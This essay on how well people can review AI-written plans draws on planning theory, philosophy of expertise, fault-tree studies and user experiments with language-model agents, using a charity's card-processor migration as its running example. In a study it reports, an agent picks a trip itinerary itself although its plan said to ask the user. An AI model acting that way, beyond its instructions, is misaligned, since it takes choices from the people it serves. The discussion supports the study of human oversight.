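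Whoever writes the model usually supplies the statements and has to make sure they are correct. In *Revealing Hidden Preconditions and Effects of Compound HTN Planning Tasks*, Olz, Biundo and Bercher (2021) investigated how a program could instead derive them from the possible breakdowns, and proved that this is "as expensive as solving the planning problem in the first place". To confirm that a fact always holds after a task, the program must show that the task can be executed in at least one way, which is already a planning problem, and then that no executable way leaves the fact false.

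They also found a faster check, which ignores the preconditions of individual actions. It runs in polynomial time, and any effect it finds to be guaranteed will hold after the task, provided that the agent can carry out the task. So a program can quickly confirm some of what a subtask would achieve, but not whether the subtask is feasible. The check reveals even less about effects that occur only in some versions of a task. For example, going to the airport may leave the car there or at home, but never both. Olz and Bercher proved that deciding whether a large set of such effects can occur together is NP-complete, even when the program ignores preconditions, though it is quick for sets of a small fixed size.

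Language models can now write abstractions of this kind, and the obvious way to test one is to refine an abstract plan into concrete actions. *Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that tries to do this step by step. The procedure reports an error if an abstract action has no refinement, or if the concrete actions end without reaching the goal. However, like any simulation, this test needs a complete model of the concrete actions.

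### The charity's breakdown with its promises written out

The five-step plan for the charity looks different once somebody writes down what each step needs and what it must achieve for the rest of the plan to work. The planner's promise about each step is that it will achieve this.

| Step | Needs | Promise | Is the promise true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a new provider | Nothing | The charity has an account that can charge cards | Yes, once it has opened the account |
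| Export the member list | Access to the list | The file contains all that the new system needs to charge each donor | No: the card numbers are missing |
| Import the list into the new system | A file with all that the new system needs | The new system charges each donor every month | No: it has neither cards nor subscriptions |
| Close the old account | Monthly charges running in the new system | The old processor charges nobody | Yes |
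| Tell the members | Monthly charges running in the new system | Members know that their donations continue | No: the donations have stopped |

The promise about the export is the first to fail, and no way of exporting the list can make it true. Closing the old account does what the planner promised, but it causes the damage because its precondition isn't met when the agent reaches that step.

A more cautious planner might promise only that the exported file contains names and addresses. That promise is true, but then the import step needs something that no earlier step supplies. The manager could find this mismatch by comparing two rows of the table, without knowing how card processing works. The rows of the original table agree with each other, so finding its false promise requires knowing what is in the file.

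Suppose the AI had instead proposed a vaguer breakdown: choose a provider, move the donors across, close the old account, tell the members. "Move the donors across" could at best include securely transferring the cards and setting up new subscriptions for everyone, and at worst mean copying a list of names. The plan reaches the goal under the optimistic description but not under the pessimistic one, so it is undecided. It is less wrong than the five-step version, because a good refinement exists, but approving it would settle little. The manager could leave "tell the members" vague for now, but should have the AI work out how it will move the donors before agreeing to close the account.

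## What a reviewer has to know to spot a flawed breakdown

The charity's manager had to know something about card processing to find the false promise in the five-step plan. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about how much a judge has to know. Whether judging a plan takes less expertise than writing one depends on who is right.

### Telling a doctor from a pretender

Plato's *Charmides* gives an early argument that judging expertise in a subject requires knowing that subject. Critias defines wisdom as a "science of science", a general ability to recognise knowledge and ignorance. Socrates asks whether someone with only this ability could tell a real physician from a pretender. Such a person might see that the physician knows something. But sciences differ by their subject matter, he argues, and medicine is about health and disease. A proper test would therefore consist of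 questions about health and disease, and only someone who knows medicine can judge the answers. Socrates concludes that an expert can recognise only "his fellow in art or wisdom".

Socrates also describes what people would gain if the general ability existed. For anything they did not know how to do, they would find people who did, hand the work over and trust them. A principal who delegates to an AI agent hopes for much the same, but Socrates thinks no such ability exists.

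The argument leaves out results. A patient who knows no medicine can still notice which doctors' patients recover, and a reviewer can likewise ask how a planner's earlier plans turned out. But a good record doesn't show whether the current plan is flawed.

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that the skills that make someone competent in a field are often the same skills needed to evaluate competence, "one's own or anyone else's". For example, someone who can't write a grammatical sentence can't tell whether a sentence is grammatical. The paper is famous for its finding that students who did worst on tests of humour, logic and grammar thought they had done better than average. How well those students judged other people's work matters more for plan approval.

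The psychologists gave 84 Cornell students a 20-question grammar test and later invited back 17 from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top. Each graded five other students' tests by estimating how many answers were right. The average correlation between these grades and the true scores was 0.37 for the weaker students and 0.66 for the stronger ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. The weaker students were off by about 3.5 questions per test and the stronger ones by about 1.8.

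So the weaker students were worse judges, though the grades they gave still contained some information. The test also favored the thesis, because to grade an answer a student had to work out which of five options was right, which amounts to taking the test again. When Leike and colleagues assumed that evaluating is easier than producing, they made an exception for tasks of roughly this kind.

In another experiment by Kruger and Dunning, 140 students solved ten logic puzzles about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The bottom quarter got an average of 0.3 right. Half of the students then spent about ten minutes on a training packet, and everyone marked each of their own answers right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, the untrained students judged 3.5 of their ten answers correctly on average, and the trained students 9.3. This supports the thesis, since training people to recognise the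 right answer also trains them to find it. But it also shows that the missing knowledge can be small. The charity's manager needed only a few facts about card data, and could have learned them in ten minutes if somebody had known which facts to teach.

### What the statistical criticism leaves standing

Later researchers challenged the best-known part of the paper. Some, including Magnus and Peresetsky in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (2022), attribute the pattern to statistics. A low score is partly bad luck, and someone near the bottom of a scale has far more room to guess too high than too low. If everybody guesses "a bit above average", low scorers will overestimate themselves and high scorers will underestimate themselves, even if they all have equal insight.

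In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) gave visual reasoning puzzles to students and graduates and got 151 usable sets of results. They measured skill on one group of puzzles and self-knowledge on another, so that luck on the first could not distort the second. Participants rated their confidence in their answer after each of the 90 puzzles in the second group. McIntosh and colleagues concluded that the classic pattern is a statistical artefact. Poor performers were appropriately less confident than good ones, but their confidence was a poorer guide to which of their answers were right.

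The criticism therefore undermines the idea that the least skilled people are unusually deluded about how they compare with others. People who know less still seem to be worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which a plan reviewer needs to do. Their lower confidence is useful in plan approval, because a reviewer who feels unsure can ask for help.

Reviewers may not feel unsure about a plan written in everyday language, though. Kruger and Dunning observed that people readily admit they can't rebuild an engine or translate Slovenian proverbs, because they have no idea where to start. But everybody understands a step like "export the member list". A reviewer may then judge the plan by whatever is easy to see. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, argue that a novice evaluating an AI's answer about an illness might focus on its tone or length,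 while a clinician would check whether it gets the urgency right. They have a stake in this claim because they build evaluation systems based on expert judgement, and they support it with older research on expertise rather than a test of their own.

### Good judges who can't do the work

Aristotle argues in the *Politics* (IntraText translation) that the makers of some products are not the only judges of them, or even the best ones. He says that the person who lives in a house judges it better than its builder does, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter who made it, and a guest judges a meal better than the cook.

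All three judge a finished product by using it. A guest who saw only the cook's shopping list and timetable would lose much of this advantage. The guest could still object to a dish, but might not realise that two roasts won't fit in the oven. A future householder can see from the architect's drawings that there is no bedroom for a grandmother, but not that a beam is too thin. Users know what they want from the product, but this helps them judge a proposal only where it shows whether they will get it.

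The pilot also has expertise that the carpenter lacks, and a principal can be in the same position. The charity's manager, for example, may know nothing about card processing but a great deal about the donors.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans gave this side a modern theory. They distinguish people who can practise a specialism from people with "interactional expertise", who can discuss it competently but cannot do it. Their main example is Collins himself, who spent years studying physicists who search for gravitational waves. According to a review of their book in American Scientist, he could talk about the subject well enough to pass for an expert but could not perform the experiments or work through the mathematics.

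Collins and Evans also tested the idea on other people. In Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You*, Collins explained that the first experiments used colour-blind people, who answered a judge's questions in writing while pretending to see colours normally. They were hard to detect because they had spent their lives among people who talk about colour. Such a test shows that people can learn how specialists talk without sharing their abilities, but not that they could find an error in a specialist's plan.

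The book's stronger claim, according to the summary *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), is that interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently about a field without practising it, is enough to judge work in that field. Collins and Evans call this technical connoisseurship, and one example is an architect who can recommend tiles without ever having laid one. *Spot the physicist*, a critical review in Physics World, disputes how far this extends. Collins and Evans thought that interactional expertise was what mattered in peer review. The Physics World reviewer would rather have a paper on gravitational waves refereed by a physicist from another field than by a sociologist who could talk about them, because calculating, analysing data and trying to get equipment to work are central to science. Similarly, someone reviewing a plan who has only heard a step discussed may not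 know what usually happens when people attempt it.

Even if Collins and Evans are right that a judge doesn't need to have done the work, the judge still needs knowledge, and Collins said that keeping up with a field requires immersion in the specialists' conversation. A manager who has commissioned twenty website moves might therefore judge a plan for the next one well without being able to write any code, but one who has never commissioned a move lacks both that knowledge and the practical skill.

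### Six kinds of flaw

A breakdown can be wrong in at least six ways, and each takes different knowledge to notice. To spot steps that conflict with the principal's wishes, a reviewer has to know those wishes. General logic is enough to catch some other flaws, such as a step that imports a file before it exists. Some flaws take domain knowledge, which covers how people in a field do their work and how that work goes wrong. Others take local knowledge, meaning facts about one organisation that general expertise does not supply, such as that a charity's treasurer is away in June.

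| Flaw | Example in the charity's move | Knowledge that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread goal | The plan picks the processor with the lowest fees, but the manager wanted better service for donors | The principal's wishes |
| Missing step | Nobody transfers the card numbers | Usually domain knowledge; local knowledge if the need is peculiar to the charity |
| Impossible step | "Download all card numbers as a spreadsheet" | Domain knowledge; local knowledge if the obstacle is inside the charity |
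| Wrong order | The old account closes before the new subscriptions start | General logic if the plan states what each step needs; otherwise domain knowledge |
| Needless step | Every donor re-enters their card details, although the processors could transfer them | Domain knowledge; local knowledge if the charity has already done the work |
| Poor choice among workable breakdowns | All donors move on one day, although a trial with fifty would expose problems | Domain and local knowledge to foresee the consequences; the principal's wishes to weigh them |

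Approval works best for catching a misread goal, because the principal is the authority on what they want. A manager who cares more about service than fees can object to "choose the cheapest processor" without any expertise. But the principal can miss a misread goal when it depends on a technical detail. Suppose the plan moves all "active" donors, and the old system counts donors as active only if they have paid in the last 30 days. The plan would lose most donors who give once a year. The manager wants to keep those donors, but has to know the system's definition to see the problem.

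An impossible step at least appears in the breakdown, where the manager can ask about it. The manager may not know whether a charity can download card numbers, but can ask the old processor. With domain knowledge, the manager doesn't need to ask about every step. But domain knowledge doesn't always settle whether a step will work. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it.

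Experts can also miss a flaw because they lack a local fact. Slovic and colleagues cite the nuclear reactor at Browns Ferry, Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the cables that controlled the safety systems ran too close together. An engineer with only a diagram of five separate systems could not have found this weakness. Some local facts are in documents that an AI agent could read, but others are known only to the staff.

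A reviewer relying on general logic can spot a wrong order only when the dependencies are clear. Anyone can see that exporting a list comes before importing it. But a newcomer might think it tidy to close the old account early, not realizing that it must stay open until the new subscriptions are running.

A needless step wastes effort but rarely ruins a plan. The greater danger is that a reviewer without domain knowledge may mistake a precaution for a needless step. A manager who wanted to simplify the move might delete "charge one donor as a test", leaving the plan worse than the AI's draft.

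### Two designs that both work

Choosing between workable breakdowns can be hard even for someone who understands every step. The computer scientist David Parnas gave an example in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), which considers a program that indexes a list of titles. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each title to the end, keeps every version, and sorts the versions of all the titles alphabetically. "Pride and Prejudice" would also appear as "and Prejudice Pride" and "Prejudice Pride and", so a reader could look it up under any of its words.

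Parnas compared two ways of dividing the program into modules, parts that different programmers can write separately. The first design has a module for each stage of the work: reading the titles, producing the versions, sorting them and printing the result. The second has a module for each design decision that might change. For example, one module contains all the code that depends on how the computer stores the titles, and the other modules can reach the titles only through it.

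Both designs work, and Parnas noted that the assembled programs could even be identical. The designs differ when somebody wants to change how the program stores titles. Programmers have to change every module in the first design, because all of them rely on the storage format, but only one in the second. Some changes, such as a new input format, don't reveal this difference because they affect only one module in either design.

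A reviewer who doesn't know which changes are likely has little basis for choosing the second design. Experienced programmers know that storage formats tend to change, but perhaps only people in the organisation know that it will soon have ten times as many titles. The first design may even look better because it reads like a list of steps, although Parnas thought that starting from a flowchart of the stages was almost always a mistake.

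Seeing the output wouldn't help a reviewer much, since both programs print the same index. Someone who judges by use, like Aristotle's householder, would have to wait until somebody needed to change the program.

### Steps that are not there

Missing steps are particularly hard for reviewers to spot. Checking a plan often feels easier than writing one because people can recognise a good idea without having had it. Many people who would never have thought of "arrange a secure transfer of the card numbers", for example, would see the point as soon as they read it. But when a plan omits a step, the reviewer has to think of it, which the planner has already failed to do. The charity's plan has five steps to question, but it could lack any number of others.

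In experiments published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied how well people notice gaps in a breakdown. They used a fault tree, a diagram that divides the ways something can fail into branches, to show why a car might not start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems".

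Slovic and colleagues showed 93 college students the full tree. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

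Students with the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems" and 39% to the three branches that the first shortened tree lacked. Students with that shortened tree would have put 46.8% under "other" if they had fully allowed for the missing branches, but they put only 14% there. The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics who had an average of about 15 years' experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the first shortened one. The last column of the table gives the proportion of the missing branches' share that each group moved to "other".

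| Group and tree | "Other" with full allowance for the gap | Actual "other" | Proportion of the missing share moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues described the mechanics as "almost as insensitive as lay persons" to the missing branches. That seems too harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share, compared with 16% for students with the same tree, although the groups of mechanics were small. In a later experiment, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people with more domain knowledge were also more accurate and less biased but still did not adjust completely.

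The mechanics who saw the full tree blamed the ignition for about a quarter of all starting failures. Those whose tree omitted the ignition presumably also knew that ignition systems fail, but much of what they knew didn't affect their estimates. So a reviewer can have the right domain knowledge and still overlook a missing step.

In a second experiment by the same researchers, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a starting failure from any cause was less likely than people who saw the full tree did. By analogy, a plan that leaves out some difficulties could make the whole project look safer.

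Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the original result. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability). They may think of them but assign them to a remaining branch, for instance by counting a faulty starter motor as a battery problem (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important (credibility).

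For plan review, it matters which explanation is right. A warning that the plan may be incomplete could help a reviewer who trusts the planner too much, but it is less useful to one who can't think of the missing step. If people in the experiments had merely put the causes under other branches, the results would exaggerate how much they overlooked.

Nobody asked the participants to search for missing branches, so a reviewer who deliberately looks for gaps might do better. But forgetting a step can make a whole plan fail, while forgetting a cause of car trouble only makes an estimate less accurate. Experiments in which lay people review AI-written plans are a more direct test.

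Several reviewers may notice a flaw that a single reviewer would miss. Aristotle suggested that ordinary people may judge as well as specialists or better when they judge as a group, even if each is a worse judge alone. If each of five reviewers had an independent 30% chance of thinking of a missing step, the chance that at least one would think of it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. But five people who all know nothing about card processing are not independent, and adding a sixth like them wouldn't help. The charity would gain more from one person who had changed processors before.

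A second plan can also help the manager spot a missing step. If it included a card transfer and the first plan didn't, the manager could notice the difference and ask about it. Comparing the plans wouldn't reveal a step that both planners overlooked.

Someone new to the field may even notice a gap that an expert misses, because experts can fill in gaps as they read. An expert who sees "move the donors across" may assume it includes the card numbers, because no competent colleague would leave them out, though an AI agent might. A newcomer wouldn't assume this and may ask what exactly will move. But judging the answer takes expertise. If the agent replies "names, addresses and donation history", the newcomer may well be satisfied, while the expert would ask about the cards.

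## Experiments with people reviewing AI-written plans

Three recent experiments come closer to plan approval than the fault-tree experiments, which asked people to estimate how often each part of a car fails. Participants read plans written by language models and judged whether they would work, what was wrong with them, or which of two would help more. The tasks were everyday errands, short pieces of office writing, and maths and trivia questions, so they required little specialist knowledge. If people can easily judge plans on subjects they understand, these participants should have done well.

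### Trust in sound and flawed plans

He and colleagues gave each participant six errands to complete with an AI agent in a simulated environment. They recruited 347 people online and kept 248 after dropping those who failed attention checks and four whose plans were mostly low quality. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model. It wrote a plan with numbered main steps and details under each, then turned each main step into a single action, such as a bank transfer.

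About half of the participants could edit the plan before the agent started, and the others had to use it unchanged. Independently of this, about half could check and correct each action during execution. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

He et al. rated every plan from 1 to 5, giving a 5 only to plans that covered all the requirements with all the necessary details. Three of the agent's plans got a 5 and three got lower ratings. Participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted a plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted that trust as "calibrated" if the participant said yes to a plan rated 5 or no to a plan rated lower.

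Participants trusted most of the plans, whether sound or flawed. Depending on the task and the group, 75% to 97% of participants had calibrated trust on the three sound plans, but only 3% to 27% did on the three flawed ones. The average calibration score in every group was 50% or 51%, and someone who trusted all six plans without reading them would have scored 50%. The correlation between trust in a plan and its quality was 0.056, which is close to zero.

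The table shows the results for the 63 participants who could neither edit the plan nor step in during execution.

| Errand | Flaw in the plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Two transactions in one main step | 89% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card debt | No step to look up the full card number | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | A last step that matches no available action | 90% | 44% |
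| Set alarms | None | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | None | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of this group trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a sound one.

The last column shows that the scoring was sometimes unfair to participants. Calibrated trust measures how closely they agreed with the researchers' ratings better than it measures how well they predicted the outcome. The credit card plan lacked a step, but the agent still got the right result 78% of the time, so people who trusted it were usually right about the outcome. The plan for Japan had the top rating but nearly always failed, because the agent chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Overall, plans rated 3 or 4 led to a correct result 59% of the time, compared with 67% for plans rated 5.

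The currency errand is stronger evidence, because the unedited plan failed every time and 89% of this group trusted it. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both under the heading "Conduct foreign exchange transactions", and since the agent took only one action for each main step, it bought the euros and stopped. Participants could spot the problem only if they knew about this limit, which a tutorial had explained to them shortly before. Most had the knowledge they needed but did not apply it, much like the mechanics who overlooked the missing ignition branch.

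A pilot group had rated the currency, credit card and repair errands as riskier than the others. These were also the three errands with flawed plans, so participants may have been more careful with the flawed plans, but if so, it didn't help them much.

### What happened when people could edit

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split a step in two 126 times.

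Editing raised the average rating of the worst plan, the one for exchanging currency, from 2.0 to about 2.4. Splitting one step would have fixed the plan, and people had the tool to do it, but the proportion of correct results rose only from zero to between 10% and 13%.

The other five plans became slightly worse on average. The repair plan fell from 3.0 to between 2.7 and 2.9, although it only needed its last step deleted. The three sound plans fell from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Some decline was inevitable once people edited them, because they already had the highest possible rating. But editing also made execution worse. Among participants who could not step in later, the agent set the alarms correctly for 95% of those who had to accept the plan and 75% of those who could edit it.

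Across all six errands, editing the plan did not measurably improve the results. The agent got the right result 54% of the time when participants had no say, 47% when they could only edit the plan, and 56% when they could both edit the plan and correct the actions. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Participants who edited plans reported more mental effort and frustration, and were less confident in the plans, but their trust matched the plans' actual quality no better than other participants' did. One participant found the planning hard and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

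Stepping in during execution helped with the trip to Japan. Correct results rose from 6% to 23% among people with the unedited plan, because they could see which itinerary the agent had chosen and object to it. Under the plan, the agent was supposed to ask the user to select an itinerary, but it chose one itself. More than three-quarters of them still ended up with the wrong trip, even though the request listed what the trip should include.

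### Prompts that make a reviewer question the plan

If people approve plans because the plans look fine, software could require them to think before they approve. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to consider a second possible diagnosis before accepting the first.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried this on AI-written plans with 214 people, most in Britain and the rest in the United States. In each of five writing tasks, participants saw a request with its source material, then a plan and a draft based on that plan. OpenAI's GPT-4o had produced the plans and drafts in advance, so everyone saw the same ones. Participants rated how close to ready the work was, answered the prompts for their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers then checked whether the feedback identified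 the flaw in the work or, if there was none, wrongly reported one.

Two of the plans were sound, and the other three each had one planted flaw:

- **A wrong step.** The task was to report on user reviews of an app. Many users complained that their notes failed to sync and their reminders vanished, but the plan included a step to emphasise the positives.
- **A missing step.** The task was to summarise a council meeting for the mayor, including the action items. No step in the plan covered the action items.
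- **Needless steps.** The plan for summarising a news article contained irrelevant steps.

A reviewer needed no special training to notice that the plan left out the action items mentioned in the request. Even so, participants' feedback was less accurate on the three flawed plans than on the two sound ones. Each kind of flaw appeared in only one task, so the experiment can't show which kind is hardest to notice, and Ghosh and colleagues don't claim that it does.

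The experiment used two kinds of prompt. The assumptions prompt had participants open at least one step of the plan and identify what the AI had taken for granted, either by choosing from a list or in their own words. The what-if prompt had them pick the most critical step and describe what would happen if it failed or changed. Forty-five people answered only the assumptions prompt, 50 answered only the what-if prompt, 59 answered both, and 60 received no prompt.

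For the step about emphasising positives, the two assumptions listed were that highlighting positives keeps the team confident and this matters most, and that a balanced view is more persuasive. These options nearly reveal the flaw, so anyone who opened that step got a hint as well as a reason to think. The missing step had no list because both prompts ask only about steps in the plan, though they might indirectly lead a reviewer to think of an absent step.

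In the raw results, the assumptions group had the lowest rate of overreliance (accepting a flawed plan and draft as sound), and the what-if group had the highest. That difference was statistically significant but modest, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had no prompt.

Ghosh and colleagues also ran a regression to estimate the effect of each prompt, allowing for differences between participants and between tasks. The result was in the opposite direction.

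| Group | Rank by accuracy in the raw results | Accuracy estimated by the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions prompt | 1 (most accurate) | 33% |
| Both prompts | 2 | 42% |
| No prompt | 3 | 52% |
| What-if prompt | 4 (least accurate) | 58% |

In the regression, people who answered the assumptions prompt had less than half the odds of being right that people with no prompt had. The paper describes the two analyses as consistent and recommends the assumptions prompt.

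Adjusting for differences between participants is unlikely to reverse the order of four groups that were similar to begin with. The regression also reverses the results for the tasks, giving higher accuracy on the flawed plans than on the sound ones. That adjustment can hardly explain this second reversal, since every participant did all five tasks. More likely, the regression counted wrong answers instead of right ones. In that case the assumptions group was right about 67% of the time and the group with no prompt about 48%, which would be good evidence for the prompt. But this is a guess, and if the regression is correct as printed, the prompt lowered accuracy. The experiment can't support a recommendation until somebody checks whether the regression is correct.

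The reviewers also saw the finished draft along with the plan, an advantage that people approving a plan don't have. Each flaw carried over into the draft, so a participant could notice that the mayor's summary had no action items without having studied the plan. In separate interviews, Ghosh and colleagues watched 12 people work. Five concentrated on the draft first, four started with the plan, and three used the plan mainly for reference. Participants in the main experiment may have found some of the flaws by judging the draft. People who see only a plan would probably find fewer.

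The interviews show how a prompt can help. One person had skimmed the draft of the app report and didn't know how to start checking it. After a prompt about assumptions, they went back to one step of the plan and realised that the AI had assumed it had information that the source material didn't contain. Other participants looked at steps they had skipped.

But people don't necessarily prefer the most effective prompts. In the main experiment, participants found the two prompts together more helpful than either alone, although the combination did not produce the lowest overreliance. One interviewee complained that the what-if prompt interrupted their thinking. Communications of the ACM describes a similar trade-off in earlier work at Harvard by Zana Buçinca and colleagues. Their forcing functions improved people's decisions when a simulated AI gave deliberately wrong suggestions, but participants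 disliked them. The people who benefited most were already more inclined to reason things through, so such prompts may be less useful to reviewers who lack that habit, even though they need more help.

### Choosing the plan that looks better

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can tell which of two AI-written plans is better. The study used 300 questions, half of them maths problems and half trivia questions that required several facts. Language models wrote two plans for each question, describing the steps towards an answer without revealing it.

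The 126 users saw a question with its two plans and chose the one they expected to help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie. They then received one of the two at random and followed it step by step, with a calculator for maths or a web search for trivia. Altogether they made 5,584 comparisons and carried out plans 4,388 times.

To find out which plan had actually helped more, the researchers had to allow for the fact that different people used each one. They borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items together. The probability that a user answers correctly on the first try is

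P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β))),

where θ is the user's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how strongly success depends on skill. If skill equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. If skill is one unit higher and γ is 1, it rises to 73%. The model uses the time taken for correct answers in a similar way. Because both plans are for the same question, the one with the lower difficulty is the more helpful.

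The plan that most users preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths problems and 56% of the trivia questions, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

These percentages probably understate people's ability. Users carried out each plan only about seven times on average, which is too few to identify the better one reliably. If one plan leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and the other 60%, and seven people try each, the worse plan will do at least as well about 29% of the time. Even a perfect judge would therefore disagree with many of the labels.

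A second comparison avoids this weakness. Users received one of the two plans at random, so Balepur and colleagues could compare people who got the plan they preferred with people who got the other one. The two groups were about equally accurate and fast.

A principal who approves an agent's plan needs to know which plan will help the agent, and that might not be the plan the principal prefers. The researchers therefore had an agent based on GPT-4o carry out the same plans. The plan people preferred was more helpful to the agent 55% of the time in maths and 49% of the time in trivia.

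One maths problem shows how a preference can mislead. A basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games. In each game she makes 4 free throws, worth one point each, and 5 two-point shots. The task is to find how many three-point shots she makes per game. The first plan works with totals. She scores 60 points from free throws and 150 from two-point shots, which leaves 135 points. That is 45 three-point shots, or 3 per game. The second plan starts with her average of 23 points per game, subtracts 4 for free throws and 10 for two-point shots, and divides the remaining 9 by 3 to get the same answer.

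Both plans are correct. Most users preferred the first, but only 30% of those who followed it got the answer right, while everyone who followed the second did. Balepur and colleagues suggest that people chose the first because adding up before dividing is familiar advice. The second keeps the numbers small, which may be why people made fewer mistakes with it.

The researchers examined all 129 cases in which most users preferred the less helpful plan. Some plans had problems that appeared only when people tried them. One question was about the country where the Auckland Aces' sport originated. One plan was to find the answer with a single search, which looked efficient, but the search engine sent a user who tried it to an irrelevant page. The other plan split the search in two, and everyone who followed it succeeded.

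In another case, users had the information they needed and still chose badly. One plan for a maths problem had a neat structure but led to a wrong answer. The other was correct but ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the result. Every user preferred the wrong plan. The rounding step was harmless but easy to see, while finding the error would have required working through the calculation.

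Users tended to prefer plans with fewer and shorter steps. In trivia they also preferred plans that repeated words from the question, and in maths they preferred plans with repetitive wording, perhaps because it looked orderly. Most of these features did not predict which plan helped more, although shorter plans did help more in trivia.

Most of the plans contained no error, because the researchers had checked them by hand. They examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans, and most had failed because the user carried out a correct step badly. For example, one step was to multiply the number of letters in "Jessica" by two dollars, and the user counted six letters instead of seven. The experiment is therefore mainly a test of ranking workable plans. The failures with flawed plans in the study by He and colleagues are better evidence on whether people notice flaws.

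### Attention, knowledge and the missing comparison

Lack of expertise can't explain all the participants' mistakes. It takes no expertise to see that the request to the council's staff asks for action items, and the people exchanging currency had just learned the rule that made their plan fail. A reviewer who knows enough to find a flaw can still approve the plan because the plan reads well or because checking it properly is tedious.

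In the experiment with errands, participants with more experience of language models trusted the agent more, but their trust in its plans was no better calibrated. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* and found that people who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people who were more confident in themselves reported more. The survey can't show that confidence in AI reduces critical thinking, since people may both trust AI more and think less when it does a task well.

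The experiments mostly did not test expertise, so they don't show that it matters little, or how much worse people do when they also lack the necessary knowledge. The charity's manager could review the plan more carefully and still not know where the card numbers are stored, though the extra care might lead the manager to ask.

People might be more careful with their own money. The participants exchanging currency spent simulated dollars and earned a five-pence bonus for a high-quality plan. Someone about to move a charity's donations has a much stronger reason to read closely. But participants also knew that researchers were assessing their work, and they had only five or six plans to review. A person who approves an agent's plans every day, and finds that most of them work, has less reason to stay alert. Professional developers are in that position, and they also know their field.

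None of these experiments compares judging a plan with writing one. Some participants edited an AI's draft, but no group in the errands experiment had to write a plan from scratch. Balepur and colleagues let users write their own plans, and those who did were slower and less accurate than users who followed an AI's plan. This suggests that the AI's plans were useful, but users chose whether to write their own, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The experiment also compared writing a plan with following one, and users who followed a plan could not reject it.

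A fair test would have the same people break down some goals themselves and review an AI's breakdown of others, and would compare the time taken and the flaws left in the plans. Either approach could turn out better. Many participants might have written worse plans than GPT-3.5-turbo did. But someone writing the currency plan from scratch might well have listed the purchase and the sale as separate steps, because the request did, and so avoided the flaw without having to notice it.

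## How software developers review plans from coding agents

Many professional developers routinely approve AI-written plans at work. They know far more about software than the charity's manager knows about card processing, so they should be better at noticing a missing or impossible step if they read the plan closely enough.

Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, nine from large software companies and one student, about how they use plans. They often gave small changes straight to an agent, because planning would only slow them down. They planned more when a feature was large, the system was unfamiliar or other teams were involved. One recalled that working without a plan had produced "a huge changeset that I cannot review".

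### Skimmed plans and a hidden constraint

Six of the ten developers skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them, or just approved them. One would read at most a page before accepting a plan. Another said that agents had asked for confirmation so often that pressing Enter had become a habit. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand.

Developers who skimmed plans often had sensible reasons. The change was easy to undo, or they expected to inspect the result anyway. One developer spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the code line by line. Another hardly reviewed the finished code because they had already read the plan. Either habit can work, but a developer who skims both, each time relying on the other review, has checked neither carefully. Skimming can also postpone work. One practitioner said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30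 minutes during deployment.

The practitioners often checked whether the agent had understood their request rather than whether its proposal would work. They found the proposal especially hard to judge when they didn't know the code.

In one case, an agent's plan relied on a software dependency that the company's network made impossible to use. The only record of this constraint was deep inside another team's wiki, so a network expert without that local knowledge would not have known about it. Another practitioner described constraints that existed only "in someone's head".

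### Two ways to review

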